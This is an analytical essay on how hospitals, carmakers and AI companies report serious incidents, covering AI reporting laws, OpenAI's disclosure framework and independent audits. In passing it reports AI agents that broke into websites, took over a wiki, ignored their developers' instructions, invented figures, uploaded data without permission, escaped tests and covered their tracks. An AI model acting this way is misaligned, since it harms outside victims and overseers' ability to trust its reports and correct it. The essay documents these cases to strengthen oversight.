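About half of US states require hospitals to report some kinds of serious harm, such as an operation on the wrong part of the body. In 2012, the federal inspectors who had found 302 harmful events in Medicare patients' records also checked whether hospitals had reported them to the states. They estimated that hospitals had reported 1 percent of harmful events to a state. States required hospitals to report only about 12 percent, because many states had no reporting system and the others covered a limited set of events. So hospitals reported roughly one in twelve of the events they had to report.

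Hospitals' own incident systems had not recorded most of the missing events either. The inspectors concluded that hospitals had more often failed to identify these events than failed to report ones they knew about. But in the later federal study, of patients discharged in 2018, hospitals had recorded eight events covered by state rules and reported only one of them. A duty to tell the state evidently doesn't help nurses recognize injuries. It also may not make hospitals pass on what nurses report, though eight events are too few to support a firm conclusion.

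England instead requires care providers to be open with patients. A public inquiry into neglect at hospitals run by the Mid Staffordshire trust led to a statutory *duty of candour*, which has applied to NHS hospitals since November 2014 and to other care providers since April 2015. After an incident that causes at least moderate harm, the provider must tell the patient or family as soon as it reasonably can, apologize, and follow up in writing. Under a 2006 law, the apology alone does not count as an admission of negligence.

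The Care Quality Commission, which regulates these providers, can prosecute one that fails to tell a patient, but the maximum fine is £2,500. It first prosecuted a provider for this in 2020, nearly six years after the duty began. The trust that runs Plymouth's main hospital admitted that it had not been open with the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after a procedure, and had not apologized in reasonable time. It paid a £1,600 fine and about £11,000 in costs.

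It is hard to believe that one prosecution in six years means nearly every hospital obeyed, since many respondents to a 2024 government call for evidence doubted it. The duty also depends on a health professional's opinion of how bad the harm was, so a hospital that grades an injury as "low" owes the patient no formal account. An inspector who reads only the incident file has no reason to question the grade.

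### Crashes that the carmaker hears about

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which fined Cruise over its incomplete reports, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Its order also covers ordinary cars with systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes until a 2025 amendment gave them five.

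In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. It told the agency that the delay came from a problem with its data collection, which it had since fixed. NHTSA could spot the delay only because Tesla eventually filed reports that included the crash dates. Checking those dates cannot reveal a crash that a company never reports.

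The deadline starts when a company learns of a crash, so a company that learns of fewer crashes has fewer to report. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received crash data from its cars when an airbag or similar device went off. Airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States. Tesla still knew more than most of its competitors, whose cars sent back less data. In the first ten months of reports, it accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA warned against using such figures to rank companies, because they partly reflect which companies' cars can send back crash data.

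Carmakers have also broken older reporting rules for long periods. In January 2015, Honda agreed to pay $70 million for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over eleven years, along with many warranty claims. It blamed data-entry errors and a misreading of the rules. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for years without anyone deciding to hide anything, if the company has no reason to look for missing reports.

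### What AI companies have to report

No broad American law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Older laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. An agent that escapes a test and harms nobody can fall outside all of these laws.

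The main rules written for AI are these:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Secrecy | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation |
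| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; violated rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National regulators | Officials must protect confidential information | Set by each country |
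| EU AI Act and its code of practice, most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and national regulators | Officials must protect confidential information | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

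New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be amended. The amendments brought it much closer to California's law but kept the shorter deadline. Large developers can already register under the act, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it obeys the AI Act, which is mandatory.

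For a company that considers only its own costs, the European penalty would be a much stronger reason to disclose than California's. In the earlier example, disclosing a failure costs $10 million. If the company hides it and gets caught, it pays the same $10 million plus a fine. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, hiding the failure is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 91 percent. A European fine of 3 percent would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, so hiding the failure would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were below about 1.6 percent (10 ÷ 610). However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026.

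Companies can also dispute when the deadlines start. OpenAI's on-call staff identified the agents' message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped its significance on July 5. Under a rule that counts from "discovery", a company could argue that the reporting period began only when its leaders understood what the staff had found. If staff are afraid to report to their managers, that period may never begin.

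The Next Web pointed out that none of the European code's deadlines applied to OpenAI's takeover of the German wiki. OpenAI reported the takeover to the Commission anyway, though perhaps only after the press coverage.

### Why California's law missed the break-in

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but California said the break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's wording suggests this was because nobody stole a model, nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

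Under the remaining category, deception, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exception doesn't apply. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes the first judgment about that, and few companies would volunteer to a state agency that their own model had made a catastrophe more likely.

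Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Such incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. SB 1047 would have been a better fit for the events of July, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

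SB 53 follows the principle, described by Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, of trusting companies to manage risks and publish their evidence while giving the government power to check. Such a law needs a good supply of incident reports because they are among the few kinds of evidence that can contradict a company's published account of its safety. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

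On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent oversight while companies train and use their models, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. California would also set the baseline safety standards itself. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide how much of this becomes law.

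He had already signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws could matter more than a lower reporting threshold, because the hospital evidence suggests that organizations mostly fail to report the events a wider duty adds, unless someone else is looking for them.

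### OpenAI's own reporting framework

OpenAI filled part of the legal gap voluntarily with the framework it released after the wiki episode, on September 16, 2026. The process works as follows, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*:

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment.
2. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks.
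3. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. A larger investigation takes longer, though the company may issue an early notice.
4. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, but whom the reviewers overrule, can appeal to senior leaders.

The framework addresses several of the reasons people stay silent. An engineer no longer has to decide alone whether odd behavior is an incident, because suspicion is enough to flag it. OpenAI says it leans toward openness when it is unclear how significant a case is, so a near miss could qualify. The deadlines also make it harder to postpone a report until after a launch. But the framework contains no known promise of leniency for engineers who flag their own failures.

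The slowest track generally covers complex cases that involve third parties. This is reasonable, because a company should warn the victim and help close the security hole before publishing instructions for exploiting it. But the Hugging Face break-in, the German wiki and the Australian Medicare portal would probably all have landed on this track, which is the only one without a fixed target. Legal and security obligations can delay the release of details on any track. The final appeal goes to senior leaders, although unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki.

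OpenAI still decides which cases qualify, but the six reports it published with the framework contained embarrassing incidents. OpenAI found 27 working notes in which an unreleased model had written instructions to ignore its developers' messages. Another model searched public code for other people's access keys, then invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. In two cases, in October and January, models uploaded data to public websites without asking the user.

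OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described the six reports as behavior the company had observed in the previous six months. If so, the company took more than four months to notice the October upload, and the public learned of it about eleven months after it happened. A target of six business days can't do much about a failure that nobody notices for months.

The framework's short record since then is mixed. When OpenAI published the six reports, it had known about the Medicare incident for more than a month but left it out. It had told the Australian agency only six days before publishing, so it may have been right to let the agency investigate before going public. But the public heard about the incident from the Australian government, and about the Wikimedia edits from the Wikimedia Foundation, rather than from OpenAI.

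OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many cases employees have flagged, how many of those cases reviewers rejected, or how often it met its targets. Publishing these numbers would take little effort and would show whether the framework is working. The numbers wouldn't cover failures that employees never flagged, which only an independent search of the logs could find.

### Finding failures without a confession

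Reviewers can find incidents in logs without the people involved admitting anything. OpenAI found the Medicare case this way when it reviewed past agent runs, weeks after the incident was logged.

Random audits can measure common failures but usually miss rare ones. If one run in 100 contains a minor failure, an auditor who reads 10,000 random runs will see about 100 failures, enough to calculate a useful capture rate. If one run in a million contains a serious escape, the same auditor has about a 1 percent chance of seeing any. Software can search every run for the rare cases, but a filter that wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would produce about a million false alarms in a billion runs, and somebody would have to sort through them.

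Victims keep their own logs, which the company that caused the failure can't edit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Wikimedia searched its records and the Nightingale researchers searched the open web. They found events that OpenAI either hadn't noticed or hadn't disclosed, without asking any employee to take a risk.

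Outsiders can find only what leaves a trace outside the company. An agent that breaks into a website leaves records there. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose leaves a record on the developer's servers and perhaps on the patient's phone, but the patient and the pharmacist may both fail to connect the harm to the chatbot. The wiki case was also unusually easy to detect because about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which researchers can't count on in future cases.

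The best outside look at failures inside AI companies came from METR in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models and extensive unpublished information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, including by escaping test environments, making up results and trying to cover their tracks. This count is a minimum because METR depended on what the companies chose to share. It also can't be used to calculate a capture rate, because METR didn't compare the incidents with a full list of what staff had reported. But the incidents show that companies will hand over unflattering information to an outsider they trust, at least when their competitors do the same.

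### Letting investigators inside

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have gone further under other conditions. They would then look for the cause in training and test whether the company's planned fix would remove it. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

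Crash investigators ask why a part failed instead of only recording that it broke. Investigating AI failures in a similar way uncovers withheld information better than a duty to report alone. Staff can leave a fact out of a report, but it is much harder for them to keep their story consistent when an investigator can rerun the model and read the original records.

Outside investigators may rely on AI from the company they are investigating. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that METR and Redwood Research used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's own AI services to examine the Hugging Face incident. The two groups warned that this could weaken the investigation. Few people could read the many records involved without help from a model, but a model from the company under investigation could share the flaws it is being used to find.

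The bigger dispute is about how much access outside evaluators get. On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to Abdullahi's (2026) *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four groups: METR; the nonprofit lab Transluce; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

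The terms were a good deal narrower than the promise. They can be set against what METR had said an incident investigator would need:

| What METR wants investigators to have | What OpenAI's pilots offer |
|---|---|
| Every model involved in the incident | METR can sample versions of the model from OpenAI's largest training run of one type; Transluce gets "a handful" of models |
| Complete records of what happened | METR gets training, test and monitoring records from that run; Transluce gets many past transcripts |
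| Interviews with staff | Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Searches of the training data | Apollo gets the data that OpenAI considers relevant |

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the pilots assess its models, tests and monitors in general rather than investigate one incident. Within its selected run, METR also sets its own priorities and looks for misbehavior that OpenAI's monitors missed, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That comes close to measuring a monitor's capture rate. Mowshowitz, usually a harsh critic, was glad the pilots existed but concluded they fell short of Altman's pledge.

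The rules on who can talk to outside evaluators matter most to an employee with something to report. If someone outside the approved group contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer therefore couldn't admit a hidden failure to an outsider without the employer knowing. Few people are likely to try, because in October OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says he was fired for how he communicated with METR.

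Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. The right offers real protection because a long list of refusals would embarrass OpenAI, but readers still wouldn't learn what the employees had said.

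Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar restrictions for its six weeks on site. Transluce accepts no payment, controls its own report, and will publish which access requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can ask for redactions. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation is OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and the committee will see the full findings.

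Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased research model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Under these terms, an assessor who found early signs of the same behavior in such a model could tell OpenAI and the committee but not Hugging Face.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show whether staff recognized a failure on the day it happened. Slack also contains personal conversations and trade secrets unrelated to safety, so a company has fair reasons to hesitate. It could let an investigator search only a limited period after a known incident.

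OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't yet approved. Within three weeks, however, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may now be unable to reach a firm conclusion.

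Hiring auditors will be the next test of outside detection. OpenAI has presented its pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until a month later, on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

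An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own procedures could approve a company whose procedures treat the takeover of a stranger's website as nothing new. Koch, who supports AI whistleblowers, argued in October that OpenAI's dismissals had already exposed the risks of self-policing. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors under any of these schemes would be far more useful if they compared a sample of logs with the company's incident tracker.

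### Would wider duties make companies share less?

Industry groups often argue that broad reporting duties backfire. A company that now shares near misses may stop if a regulator could treat them as evidence of a violation. Once reporting is compulsory, lawyers write the reports and tend to include only what the rule requires. Staff spend the first days after an incident filling in forms for several governments instead of fixing the problem. And if the duty applies only once a company knows about an incident, the company has a reason to avoid finding out.

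Tesla's crash data do show that a reporting duty can make the company with better sensors look worse, and lawyers in cybersecurity do discourage written findings that could end up in court. But AI companies have also disclosed a lot voluntarily, without a general duty to report. For instance, Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Merken and Scarcella noted. Companies have the most reason to hide failures like this one, which are their own and affect outsiders.

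The argument is weaker against having any duty at all. Voluntary sharing in AI revealed the wiki episode only after researchers had already found it, and the cyberattacks that listed companies withheld tended to be more severe than those they disclosed. Compulsory reporting also doesn't necessarily reduce voluntary reporting. American airlines must report accidents to federal investigators, and pilots still send NASA tens of thousands of voluntary reports a year about smaller errors.

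Pennsylvania is a harder case for the industry's argument because its reporting duty for hospitals is one of the broadest in the country. Hospitals there must report near misses as well as harm, and the state keeps the reports confidential. Hospitals and other facilities file more than 200,000 reports a year, the great majority about events that hurt nobody. Nobody knows what share of all near misses gets reported, but the broad duty has not stopped staff from reporting minor events, perhaps because the state collects the reports to learn from them and patients' lawyers can't easily obtain them.

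The US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human* proposed requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, since the public has a right to know about those. Near misses and minor harm would go to separate voluntary systems whose records stayed out of court. CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, links mandatory and voluntary reporting more closely. It requires companies to report major attacks within 72 hours and limits how regulators and opponents in court can use the reports. Voluntary reports get the same protection, so a lawyer who isn't sure whether an incident must be reported has less reason to advise silence.

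An AI law could copy that arrangement, but its list of incidents that must be reported should begin with what the system did rather than how many people it hurt. An engineer can check a log on the first night to see whether an agent entered someone else's system without permission, but a company's lawyers can debate for a month whether the same event "materially increased catastrophic risk". The reporting deadline should run from when any employee responsible for the system knows about the incident, so that a company gains nothing by keeping its leaders uninformed. A company should lose its protection for an incident it knew about if an auditor, a victim or a researcher reported it first.
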